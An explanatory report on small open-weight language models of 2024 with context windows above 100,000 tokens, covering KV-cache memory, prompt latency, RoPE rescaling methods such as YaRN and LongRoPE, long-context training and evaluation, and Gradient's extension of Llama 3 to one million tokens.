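# Small open-weight language models of 2024 with context windows above 100,000 tokens, and how much of the window they could use

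## Context windows and what a long prompt costs

A language model's context window is the most text it can process at once, including both the prompt, which is everything the user or application supplies, and the model's answer. Developers measure it in tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits text before the model processes it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) puts the window of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens, about a page and a half of English, and that of its successor GPT-3 at about 2,048. In 2024 Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Mistral and others released models with windows of 128,000 tokens, and a few models reached 1 million. Many were small, which here means up to about 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone could download them. Researchers soon found that most of these models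 answered well only when the input was much shorter than the window, and how much shorter depended on the task.

### Tokens and the shared window

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of character sequences, so a common word is usually one token while a rare one becomes several. For English, *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of about 1.33 tokens per word, or roughly three quarters of a word per token.

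The rate varies with the text and with the model, because developers build different vocabularies. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an example. On a sample of English, the tokenizer of Llama 2 packed 3.17 characters into each token, and the larger vocabulary of Llama 3 packed 3.94. At those rates a manuscript of 500,000 characters comes to about 158,000 tokens for the older model and 127,000 for the newer one. The same manuscript would overflow a 128K window under one tokenizer and just fit under the other. (In window sizes K usually stands for 1,024 and M for 1,048,576, so 128K is 131,072 tokens.)

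A prompt usually has to leave room in the context window for the answer. The documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for running models on a server, defines a model's context length as "prompt and output" together. A prompt of 130,000 tokens in a 128K window (131,072 tokens) leaves 1,072 tokens for the reply, or about 800 words. In a chat, the standing instructions and all earlier turns normally also count against the window.

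Books give a sense of the scale. Belcak and colleagues estimated the token counts below from the word counts of English editions, and the percentages are calculated from those estimates.

| Work | Tokens (approx.) | Share of a 128K window | Share of a 1M window |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 37,000 | 28% | 4% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 64,000 | 49% | 6% |
| *Great Expectations* | 245,000 | 187% | 23% |
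| *The Lord of the Rings* | 640,000 | 488% | 61% |
| *War and Peace* | 753,000 | 574% | 72% |

A 128K window holds a short novel with plenty of room to spare, or about half of a long Dickens novel, while a 1M window holds *War and Peace*. Windows have kept growing since 2024. The 2025 and 2026 models that Belcak and colleagues list have windows of 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens.

### Open weights and open source

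An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download. Open source is a stronger condition. Stoltz and colleagues use the term to cover the whole production process, including the training data and the code. Few models meet that standard, but the Pythia family does. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, published Pythia's training data, its code and intermediate versions of each model.

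Meta at first described its Llama models as open source, which started a dispute. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition is widely cited, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Meta attaches conditions to the use of Llama and does not publish the training data, so "open-weight" is the accurate term.

Weights alone are very useful for studying context windows because researchers can keep a copy and test exactly the same model years later. A company's online service does not guarantee this. However, researchers cannot tell from the weights which long documents a model was trained on, which matters when a test uses famous books. Users who run a downloaded model themselves also have to provide enough memory for a long prompt.

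### How a token draws on earlier text

Nearly all the models in this report are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, or list of numbers, and every layer revises that vector. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from other positions in the text.

For each token, the layer computes three new vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every token up to and including that point by multiplying the two vectors together, which gives one score per position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is the average of all the value vectors, using those weights:

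output = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here q is the query of the current token, K and V are the keys and values of all tokens so far, and d is the length of a key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the current token is a "she" late in a novel, a high score on a character's name adds information about that character to the vector for "she". The next layer works on the revised vectors, so information can pass between tokens in several steps.

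Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and different heads pick out different relations. The formula does not depend on word order, so Llama 3 adds this information by rotating queries and keys by angles that depend on their position, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE).

### The memory a prompt takes up

Because a token draws only on what precedes it, its keys and values never change once the model has computed them. Software therefore stores them for reuse instead of recomputing them for each new word of the answer. The store is the KV cache, and its size follows from the model's dimensions:

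bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of 8 billion parameters that appears in many of the tests, makes a convenient example. The configuration in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives it 32 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers that divide among 32 heads, so the head dimension is 128. It has only 8 key-value heads, since groups of four query heads share one set of keys and values. At the usual precision each number takes 2 bytes:

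2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

Each token, about four characters of text, takes up 128 KiB of cache. A prompt of 8K tokens therefore needs 1 GiB, and a full 128K window needs 16 GiB. A version of the model extended to 1M tokens would need 128 GiB to fill its window. The weights take about 16 GB regardless of prompt length, at 2 bytes for each of 8 billion parameters, so near the end of the 128K window the cache is as large as the weights.

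Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head, did much to make long windows practical in small models. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) compares several designs using the same formula. Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers and separate keys and values for each of its 40 heads, needs 0.82 MB per token, six times as much as Llama 3 8B. A 128K prompt would take 100 GiB, though Llama 2 never had a window that long. Some later designs save far more memory. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, calculates that Qwen3-Next adds only 24 KiB per token despite its 80 billion parameters, because only 12 of its 48 layers keep a cache that grows with the text.

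These figures are for one conversation. A server can use a single copy of the weights for all its users, but Raschka points out that each active sequence needs its own cache. Serving eight people with full 128K prompts at once would take 128 GiB of cache for Llama 3.1 8B, on top of the 16 GB of weights.

### The time a prompt takes

A model has to process the whole prompt before it produces the first word of an answer. The token at position n compares its query with n keys, so a prompt of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in every head of every layer. That is about 34 million comparisons for 8K tokens and 8.6 billion for 128K, so a prompt 16 times as long needs about 256 times as many. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads across its layers, so a full window takes nearly 9 trillion comparisons. Attention software such as FlashAttention moves data through memory more efficiently but makes the same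 number of comparisons.

At first, measured times rise less steeply than the square of the prompt's length. *Token Sparse Attention* (Jo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing a prompt on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card, took 0.68 seconds for 8K tokens and 31 seconds for 128K. The timing table doesn't name the model, but its speedups match those the paper gives for Llama 3.1 8B. The longer prompt took 46 times as long, rather than the 256 times that purely quadratic growth would give, because the parts of the network outside attention do a fixed amount of work per token. If the timings are split into a part proportional to length and a part proportional to its square, the squared part is about 12% of the time at 8K and about 70% at 128K.

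Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *MInference 1.0* that a Llama 3 8B model on one A100 needed 6 minutes to process a prompt of 300,000 tokens, and 30 minutes for 1 million, before it could produce its first word. Attention took more than 90% of that time. Their method cut the 30 minutes to 3 by estimating which comparisons between tokens would have large attention weights and skipping most of the others.

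Singh shows that memory traffic, rather than arithmetic, limits how fast a model writes its answer. For each new token, the hardware has to fetch all the weights and the entire cache from memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache is as large as the weights at about 122,000 tokens, so each token near the end of the window requires about twice as much data as it would after a short prompt. On a desktop machine, Belcak and colleagues found that several newer models took about twice as long per token at the long end of the range they measured. The increase was larger in the cloud, where generating a token with a 256K window cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much as with a 16K window, depending on the model. Singh's analysis suggests this is because a server normally fetches the weights once for many users but has to fetch each user's cache separately.

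### Accepted length, available memory and good answers

People use "context length" for several quantities that can differ. In practice, the advertised window is a number in a configuration file that comes with the weights. vLLM uses that number as its limit unless the user sets another. It is the most tokens the software will accept, but the user's computer may not have enough memory to hold that many.

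In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Problem with installation of Llama 3.1 8b NIM*, a user had installed the model on a rented Amazon server, but the program would not start. According to the error message, the model's maximum length was 131,072 tokens, but the memory set aside for the KV cache could hold only 30,544. At 128 KiB per token, that is about 4 GB, the memory left after the weights and other overhead. A reply advised lowering the limit to 30,544 tokens, less than a quarter of the advertised window. vLLM now has an automatic setting that picks the largest length that fits.

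Ordinary computers have even less memory. Stoltz and colleagues put the most common consumer graphics cards at around 8 to 12 GB and popular phones at 4 to 8 GB, too little to hold the 16 GB of weights. Users can shrink the weights by quantization, which stores each one with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 4 GB. Quantizing the weights does not shrink the cache, so an 8 GB card would have about 4 GB left for it, again enough for about 30,000 tokens at most. Software can also store the cache at lower precision, but this may make the answers worse.

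Many users may never notice that they have only part of the window. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, sets the default context length according to graphics memory: 4k tokens below 24 GiB, 32k from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k above that. Someone who runs Llama 3.1 8B on a typical laptop with the default settings gets about 3% of the advertised window, which is enough for about a ninth of *The Old Man and the Sea*.

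The cache formula also gives only a minimum, since Raschka notes that padding and working buffers usually push real memory use higher. The gap can be large. A user on a Hugging Face forum had read that the weights and cache of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would together need about 32 GB at full length, but ran out of memory at around 60,000 tokens on an 80 GB card. The model's dimensions cannot explain that, so the likely cause is how the user's software processed the prompt.

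More memory lets the hardware hold a longer prompt, but it does not ensure good answers. A model's effective length is the longest input at which it still reaches a set score on a given test, and it can be far shorter than both the advertised window and the longest input the hardware can hold. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3.1 8B both have 128K-token windows. Jo and colleagues tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic long-input tasks. Both scored about 95 out of 100 with 4K tokens of input, but at 128K, Llama scored 74 and Mistral Nemo scored 20.

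## 2023 to early 2024: extending windows past 100,000 tokens

In 2023 most open-weight models had short context windows after their main training. Meta trained the first LLaMA models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096. Training on longer sequences would have taken far more compute, and few documents are long enough to fill them. Developers who wanted a longer window therefore took a finished model, changed how it encodes position, and trained it a little further on long text. By February 2024 this procedure had produced 7-billion-parameter models that could usually find a sentence anywhere in about 100,000 tokens, and one that could find a number in 1 million tokens.

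### Position as rotation

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. Before a layer compares a query with a key, it rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

angle = m × b^(−2i/d)

Here m is the position, d is the head dimension, i numbers the pairs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and the constant b is the base frequency, originally 10,000. When the layer multiplies a query at position m with a key at position n, their positions affect the score only through the difference m − n. The same query and key, placed 40 tokens apart, therefore get the same score at the start of a text as at the end.

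Llama models have a head dimension of 128, so there are 64 pairs, each turning at its own speed. Pair 0 completes a circle every 6.3 tokens. The slowest, pair 63, takes 2π × 10,000^(126/128) tokens, or about 54,000. Fast pairs distinguish adjacent tokens, while slow pairs change so little per token that they can mark only large distances. A higher base slows every pair except the first. At 500,000, the base Meta later chose for Llama 3, the slowest pair completes a circle in about 2.6 million tokens.

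*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) attributes the trouble with long inputs to the slowly rotating pairs. By the formula, 46 pairs complete at least one full turn within Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens, so training covers all their angles. The other 18 do not complete a turn, and the slowest rotates only 27 degrees. At 128K tokens, the slowest pair would make almost two and a half turns, mostly through angles that never occurred in training.

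For a given query and key, the attention score is a sum of 64 waves that varies with the distance between them, and training keeps that sum reasonable only at the distances it covers. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, fitted such a sum to random points over the first 2,048 distances. It stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, one score that large would take nearly all the attention weight. This would explain why, as they describe, a model with a 2,048-token window fails to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is only 100 tokens back, at position 2,900.

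### Four ways to rescale the rotation

Chen and colleagues' remedy, position interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. It replaces m in the formula with m × L/L′, where L is the original window and L′ the new one. Extending the window from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens divides every position by 16, so token 32,000 gets the angles that token 2,000 had before. All distances stay within the range the model was trained on, but it has to adapt to neighbouring tokens that are a sixteenth of a position apart.

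That adaptation was quick. A LLaMA 7B model stretched to 16K tokens predicted books very badly at first, but after 200 training steps it did slightly better than the original had at 2,048. Without the change in rotation, 10,000 steps of training on long sequences increased the distance over which the model could retrieve a hidden number only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. A blogger known as kaiokendev independently found the same way of changing the rotation at about the same time.

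Squeezing the fast pairs along with the slow ones hurts performance. When the 7B model was extended to 32K, its score fell from 76.1 to 64.7 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Word order may matter a great deal on this test. Peng and colleagues put the practical limit of position interpolation at roughly eight times the original window.

Raising the base frequency spares the fast pairs. A Reddit user called bloc97 worked out a rule for a window s times as long:

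new b = b × s^(d/(d−2))

This leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by a factor of exactly s. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), Xiong, Liu and colleagues at Meta raised Llama 2's base from 10,000 to 500,000 and trained the model on another 400 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 32,768. When they asked a model with the old base to repeat the first sentence of the prompt, it could not use text more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens away, even after extensive training on long sequences.

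The rule gives only a starting point, and developers usually have to find the best base by trial. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes raising the base from 50,000 to 1 million for a 32K window. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) later settled on 128 million for 512K, twice what a common rule suggests.

YaRN treats each pair according to r, the number of turns it completes within the original window. With the settings that Peng and colleagues recommend for Llama models, pairs with r above 32 keep their speed, and pairs with r below 1 slow down by the full factor s, as in position interpolation. In between, the method blends the two:

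angle = m × b^(−2i/d) × [(1 − γ)/s + γ], where γ = (r − 1)/31

For Llama 2, this leaves 21 pairs unchanged, slows 18 by the full factor and slows the other 25 by less. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², about 1.8 for a 32-fold extension, which concentrates the weights on the highest-scoring tokens. Peng and colleagues found this formula by fitting a curve to the multipliers that gave the best predictions. They extended Llama 2 from 4K to 128K tokens with 600 training steps on books, in sequences of 64K tokens. This took 384 hours of A100 time for the 7B model.

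LongRoPE, which Yiran Ding and colleagues published in February 2024, replaces the fixed rule with a separate divisor for each pair, so the angle becomes m × b^(−2i/d) / λᵢ. An optimization program searches for the values of λᵢ that work best. The paper's title describes extending windows beyond 2 million tokens. Microsoft used the method to extend its Phi-3 models from 8K tokens or less to 128K.

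The methods differ in how many tokens a pair of dimensions takes to complete a full rotation. These figures come from the formulas for a 32-fold extension, from 4K to 128K tokens, with d = 128 and an original base of 10,000.

| Method | Fastest pair (i = 0) | Middle pair (i = 32) | Slowest pair (i = 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoPE | 6.3 | 628 | 54,000 |
| Position interpolation | 201 | 20,100 | 1.74 million |
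| Higher base (338,000) | 6.3 | 3,650 | 1.74 million |
| YaRN | 6.3 | 3,080 | 1.74 million |

Position interpolation reduces the rotation of the fastest pair of dimensions from 57 degrees per token to less than 2. The other two methods keep it at 57 degrees and differ only slightly for pairs that rotate at intermediate speeds.

Published accounts sometimes disagree about which model uses which method. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says Llama 3.1 uses YaRN, but *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3.1's rule separately from YaRN and points to the code for that rule.

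### What to train on, and for how long

Rescaling lets a model process long positions, but the model still needs training on them. Most university groups could not train on the 400 billion tokens that Xiong and colleagues used. In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) suspected that far fewer would be enough. They hypothesized that a model trained on 4K sequences has already acquired most of the ability to use information anywhere in its input, and that further training only has to extend this ability to greater distances.

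Choosing the text was the difficult part, because long documents come mainly from books and code, so selecting for length also changes the subject matter. Fu and colleagues started from SlimPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data that is 82% web pages, 4.5% each of code, Wikipedia and books, and small amounts of scientific papers and Stack Exchange posts. They kept those shares fixed but, within each source, raised the proportion of text from documents longer than 4K tokens from about 30% to about 70%. They then joined the documents into sequences of 80K tokens for Llama 2 7B and 64K for the 13B model, and raised the RoPE base.

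Adding more books, the usual practice, gave worse results overall. On short passages, it improved prediction of books but worsened prediction of code and Stack Exchange posts. The balanced mix had almost no such side effects.

The paper's range of 500 million to 5 billion tokens of training data combines two results. Between 500 million and 1 billion tokens were enough for good retrieval within the 80K training length. Good retrieval between 80K and 128K, lengths not seen in training, required 5 billion. At 10 billion, performance beyond 80K began to decline again, possibly because the model had overfitted to the training length. The 5-billion-token run took five days on eight A100 GPUs.

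The low training cost supports the hypothesis, at least for retrieving a single fact, but it doesn't show that harder uses of a long text would cost as little to train. The two groups also disagree about data. Xiong and colleagues concluded that an abundance of long documents was not the key to good performance, while Fu and colleagues found that retrieval was poor without the added long documents. This may be because Xiong and colleagues mostly tested prompts of up to 16K tokens, for which ordinary data may contain enough long documents, while Fu and colleagues tested up to 128K.

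### From 4K to 1 million tokens in five stages

Also in February 2024, a group at Berkeley released the Large World Model (LWM), a family of 7-billion-parameter models for text and video with a window of 1 million tokens. In *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2 7B and trained in stages on longer and longer sequences, with each stage continuing from the previous stage's model. They lengthened the sequences step by step so that most of the training took place at shorter lengths, where each token requires less computation.

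| Stage | RoPE base | Training tokens | Length of the books, in tokens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 1 million | 4.8 billion | 10K–100K | 8 |
| 128K | 10 million | 12 billion | 100K–200K | 45 |
| 256K | 10 million | 12 billion | 200K–500K | 83 |
| 512K | 25 million | 3 billion | 500K–1M | 47 |
| 1M | 50 million | 1.8 billion | over 1M | 58 |

RingAttention, the method named in the title, divides a sequence among many processors, which pass blocks of keys and values around a ring, so no single processor has to hold the whole sequence. The final training stage still used only 1.8 billion tokens, or fewer than 2,000 full-length sequences, all from exceptionally long books.

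A second round of training turned the model into a chatbot. There were few long conversations to learn from, so Liu and colleagues cut books into 1,000-token pieces and had a short-context model write a question and answer about each one. They then rejoined the pieces and placed the questions near the end, so the model being trained had to draw on text from anywhere in the sequence to answer. About 30% of the chat training used these question-and-answer sequences, and the rest was ordinary conversation.

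Extending the window barely changed most scores on short tasks, though the score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, fell from 0.39 for Llama 2 to 0.35 for the 1M model.

### Perplexity on books

Before late 2023, the main evidence that an extension had worked was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token of a text from those before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

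where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens. If perplexity falls as the model sees more preceding text, the model must be getting something out of the additional text.

A complete breakdown shows up clearly in perplexity. On a set of 100 books, the original LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of context and over 1,000 with 4,096. Extending the model to 32K with position interpolation removed the breakdown, and its perplexity fell from 7.23 at 2,048 tokens to 6.77 at 32,768. In Peng and colleagues' tests on ten long mathematical documents, a Llama 2 7B model scaled for 64K with YaRN had a perplexity above 10 at 128K, while the version scaled for 128K reached 2.37.

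Small differences in perplexity, however, can hide large differences in ability. Nearby words are enough to predict most tokens, and *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites earlier research which found that a longer context improves the prediction of only a few. A character's name from 50,000 tokens earlier may determine one word on a page, but that word barely affects the average. In Xiong and colleagues' results on books, with sequences of 32,768 tokens, the original rotation gave a perplexity of 6.55 and the raised base 6.32. The gap was less than 4%, although the original rotation had kept the model from using anything more than about 6,000 tokens back.

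Two papers from 2024 showed that a model can predict long text well yet be poor at retrieving information from it. Fu and colleagues trained one model on their data mix and another on the original data. The two predicted long text about equally well, but only the first was good at retrieving a fact from it. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derived a minimum RoPE base for each window length and found that a model with a base below it can keep its perplexity low while losing the ability to retrieve distant information. The paper calls this a superficial long-context capability.

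### The needle test

Retrieval tests require a model to reproduce information from far back in the text. In passkey retrieval, an early example, the information is a five-digit number hidden among repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. Results depend on the pass mark. Chen and colleagues reported an effective window of 32K for their models, but they required a success rate of only 20% at each distance, or two correct answers out of ten.

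In November 2023 Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test, which soon became the standard demonstration of long-context recall. The tester inserts a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco into a long stretch of unrelated essays and asks the model to recall it. The results for many text lengths and insertion points form a grid, which developers usually color green for success and red for failure. On this test, with texts of up to 128K tokens, Fu and colleagues' 7B model scored 88.0, against 87.1 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 Turbo and 57.4 for a Mistral 7B model extended with YaRN.

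A red area is strong evidence that a model cannot use part of its window. A green area is weaker evidence that it can, because the task is so easy. The needle is unrelated to the text around it, the question repeats some of its words, and the model only has to copy it out. On the needle test, Fu and colleagues' 7B model led the YaRN model by 30 points and tied with GPT-4 Turbo. On questions about the plots of whole books, it scored 27.4, about one point above the YaRN model (26.3) and 10 points below GPT-4 Turbo (37.4).

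LWM found single numbers almost perfectly throughout its 1M window, but when asked for two numbers from the same text, its accuracy at 1M was 67%. Needle accuracy fell from 96% to 55% when the share of book questions in the chat training was cut from 30% to 10%, and to 31% when there were none, even as the quality of ordinary conversation improved. A good needle score may therefore reflect practice on a very similar task, and a poor one may come from chat training that contained no long documents.

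### Lost in the middle

In July 2023, four months before Kamradt's test, *Lost in the Middle* tested how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in its input. In one experiment, models had to answer a question from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers changed only that document's position. In the other, models had to look up a value in a long list of keys and values. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was highest when the relevant item was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle, and no model did equally well at all positions.

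The documents in the first experiment were a harder background than Kamradt's essays because the wrong ones could resemble the right one. The result also meant that a single accuracy figure for a given length could mislead. Someone who always put the important document last might never notice a problem that ruined answers when it was in the middle.

The pattern changed somewhat in longer windows. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-input tests, repeated both experiments at up to 128K tokens, placing the relevant item at six depths. Models generally did best with the most recent text. Some still favoured the beginning, but in long inputs they often did better with an item in the middle than with one at the very start. The beginning of a long prompt is therefore not a reliable place to put essential text for a small model.

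### The limits of rescaling

Later research explains why changing the rotation was not enough by itself. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared attention patterns across several methods. Retrieval errors were associated with high uncertainty, meaning attention spread thinly over many tokens. Further training on longer sequences reduced the uncertainty and greatly improved results at long lengths.

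Oka and colleagues examined which pairs models rely on. In every model they studied, one narrow group of pairs, which they call the frequency band, had much larger values than the others. The band forms early in the main training, and its location depends on the base and the training length. They calculate that it should lie near the pair that completes about 0.58 of a turn over the training length. The band hardly moved when developers later extended the window with YaRN, LongRoPE or Llama 3.1's rule, so an extended model still relies on largely the same pairs as it did when trained on short text.

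Pairs slower than the band seemed to matter little in a test on 4,096 tokens. When Oka and colleagues stopped the rotation of the slowest quarter in Llama 3 8B, perplexity stayed at 2.29. Those pairs turn by at most 12 degrees over that length anyway, so they could still matter at 128K. In Phi-3, however, stopping the slowest tenth raised perplexity from 2.84 to 46, although those pairs turn by only about one degree over the same length. Oka and colleagues suggest that Phi-3's sparse attention, in which some layers skip part of the text, may be responsible.

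The same study trained small models on 512-token sequences to isolate the effect of the base. Within 512 tokens, a base of 10,000 did slightly better than a base of 512, with a perplexity of 19.4 against 19.6. At 1,512 tokens, the higher base did much worse, with 43.6 against 21.2. Bases of 500,000 and 1 million were also poor at that length. A high base therefore helps at the lengths covered in training but not far beyond them. This fits the experience of Fu and colleagues and of the LWM group that long windows need training on long sequences.

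A limit may also remain whatever base is chosen. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe two ways the rotation can fail. If the fast pairs dominate a score, a change of position alone can reverse which of two words scores higher for a query. If the slow pairs dominate, the score hardly changes from one position to the next, so the model cannot tell neighbouring tokens apart. Reducing one problem tends to worsen the other, and they prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison within one attention head must have at least one of them. The theorem does not give a maximum window for a whole model, because its many heads and layers can compensate for one another.

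The models of 2024 had not reached whatever limit exists, either. Wu and colleagues found that the main problem was reversed preferences in reasoning tasks and poor discrimination between positions in retrieval tasks. They raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 25 percentage points, without further training, by adjusting the strength of the fast pairs to suit the task.

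## 2024: the small open-weight models with windows above 100,000 tokens

Between November 2023 and October 2024, about a dozen companies and university groups released small models with windows of 128K tokens or more. Many trained their models on sequences as long as the advertised window. Alibaba trained its Qwen models at 32K and relied on users to extend the position range fourfold when running them. The Israeli company AI21 Labs replaced most of the attention layers with a kind of layer that needs less computation.

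The table lists the models in order of release. "Higher base" means the developers raised the RoPE base, and a dash means neither the model card nor the main technical report gives a training length.

| Model | Parameters | Claimed length | Release | Length used in training | Method | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-200K, Yi-34B-200K | 6B, 34B | 200K | Nov 2023 | 200K | Higher base | Yi licence, later Apache 2.0 |
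| LWM-7B-1M | 7B | 1M | Feb 2024 | 1M | Higher base | Llama 2 |
| Command R | 35B | 128K | Mar 2024 | – | Higher base | Non-commercial |
| Yi-9B-200K | 9B | 200K | Mar 2024 | 200K | Higher base | Yi licence, later Apache 2.0 |
| Phi-3 mini 128K | 3.8B | 128K | Apr 2024 | – | LongRoPE | MIT |
| Gradient Llama-3-8B 1M | 8B | 1M | Apr 2024 | 1M | Higher base | Llama 3 |
| Phi-3 medium 128K | 14B | 128K | May 2024 | – | LongRoPE | MIT |
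| GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M | 9B | 1M | June 2024 | – | Higher base | GLM-4 licence |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.6B | 128K | June 2024 | 32K | YaRN at use | Apache 2.0 |
| InternLM2.5-7B-Chat-1M | 7.7B | 1M | July 2024 | – | Higher base, rescaling at use | Commercial use on application |
| Mistral NeMo | 12B | 128K | July 2024 | 128K | Higher base | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 128K | July 2024 | 128K | Meta's own rescaling rule | Llama 3.1 |
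| MegaBeam-Mistral-7B-512K | 7B | 512K | Mid-2024 | Up to 600K | Higher base | Apache 2.0 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 52B (12B active) | 256K | Aug 2024 | – | Mamba layers | Jamba licence |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B | 7.6B, 14.7B | 128K | Sept 2024 | 32K | YaRN at use | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | 1.2B, 3.2B | 128K | Sept 2024 | – | Cut down from Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 |
| ProLong-8B-512K | 8B | 512K | Oct 2024 | 512K | Higher base | Llama 3 |

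The Apache and MIT licences allow almost any use. Cohere, the Canadian company behind Command R, ruled out commercial use of the weights, and AI21 allows it only for companies below a revenue limit. Anyone who builds on Llama must follow Meta's conditions, so Gradient's and Princeton's extended models carry Meta's licence.

Other releases that year included Microsoft's Phi-3 small and updated Phi-3.5 mini, and a 16-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek with a 128K window. Late in the year, Mistral released Ministral 8B, Cohere released Command R7B and IBM released Granite 3.1 8B. Red Hat's *Unlocking effective context length* later measured the Granite model's usable length. The main exception was Google, whose Gemma 2 9B had a window of only 8K, so AI21 had to leave it out of a comparison on long novels.

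### Training at the full length

Meta took the most cautious approach. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its engineers lengthened the training sequences in steps, moving on only when the model's scores on short tasks had fully recovered and it could solve the needle test perfectly at every length up to the new one. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 went from 8K to 128K in six stages, using about 800 billion training tokens. The paper doesn't give the number of stages for the 8B model.

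Few developers have copied the six stages. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that most of the later models it compared used two stages, typically extending the window from its original length to 32K and then to 128K. Developers used between 20 billion and 800 billion tokens for this training, and Meta used the most.

Much less training also produced working models. 01.AI, the Chinese startup that makes Yi, agreed with Fu and colleagues that light training is enough. In March 2024 it trained Yi-34B-200K on another 5 billion tokens from a mix rich in long documents, and reported that the model's needle-in-a-haystack score rose from 89.3% to 99.8%.

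Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B and training what was left to imitate the outputs of larger Llama models. Both get their 128K window from the 8B model, and their weights are small enough to fit on a phone.

### How Gradient took Llama 3 from 8K to 1M

Meta released the first Llama 3 models on 18 April 2024 with a window of 8K tokens, which disappointed many users. Gradient, a startup selling AI automation to businesses, had customers who wanted a model to read entire code repositories, its chief scientist, Leo Pekelis, said in VentureBeat's *How Gradient created an open LLM with a million-token context window*. The article adds that many companies restrict what data they send to outsiders, which rules out the long-context services of Google and Anthropic.

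Gradient AI was already preparing to extend other open models and switched to Llama 3 as soon as it appeared. In Latent Space's *How to train a Million Context LLM* (2024), co-founder Mark Huang explained that Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and that he expected a model with that much training to adapt well. The team aimed for a window of one million tokens without predicting that it would get there. It reached 256K, liked the test results and kept going. The first extended model came out a week after Meta's release, and by 29 April the company was editing the model card for the 1M version, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Gradient-1048k*.

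Huang's team changed only the RoPE base. They calculated a starting value for each length from a published formula and then adjusted it by experiment. The first few training steps showed whether a value was right. With a good base, perplexity fell straight away, and with a bad one it swung up and down, in which case they stopped the run and tried another. The model card gives these figures for the four stages, each of which continued from the one before:

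| Stage | RoPE base | Training tokens | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 15.3 million | 63 million | 8 | 202 |
| 256K | 207 million | 101 million | 32 | 555 |
| 512K | 1.06 billion | 419 million | 512 | 61 |
| 1M | 2.80 billion | 839 million | 512 | 87 |

According to Ollama's *llama3-gradient* page, the total of 1.4 billion tokens is less than 0.01% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. 839 million tokens make only 800 full-length sequences.

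The GPUs were NVIDIA L40S cards, which people mostly use for running models rather than training them. In *Training 1M context length models on NVIDIA l40s GPUs* (2024), Michael Feil and Leo Pekelis explain that Gradient chose them because the cloud company Crusoe could supply them quickly. Each card has 48 GB of memory, far too little for a million-token sequence, so Gradient used ring attention, as LWM had. Traffic between machines is the weakness of ring attention, so Gradient arranged the work to suit Crusoe's network and reported that training became 33 times faster. The table supports a large gain, since each GPU processed about 3.3 times as many tokens per hour in the 1M stage as in the 256K stage, although the sequences were four times as long.

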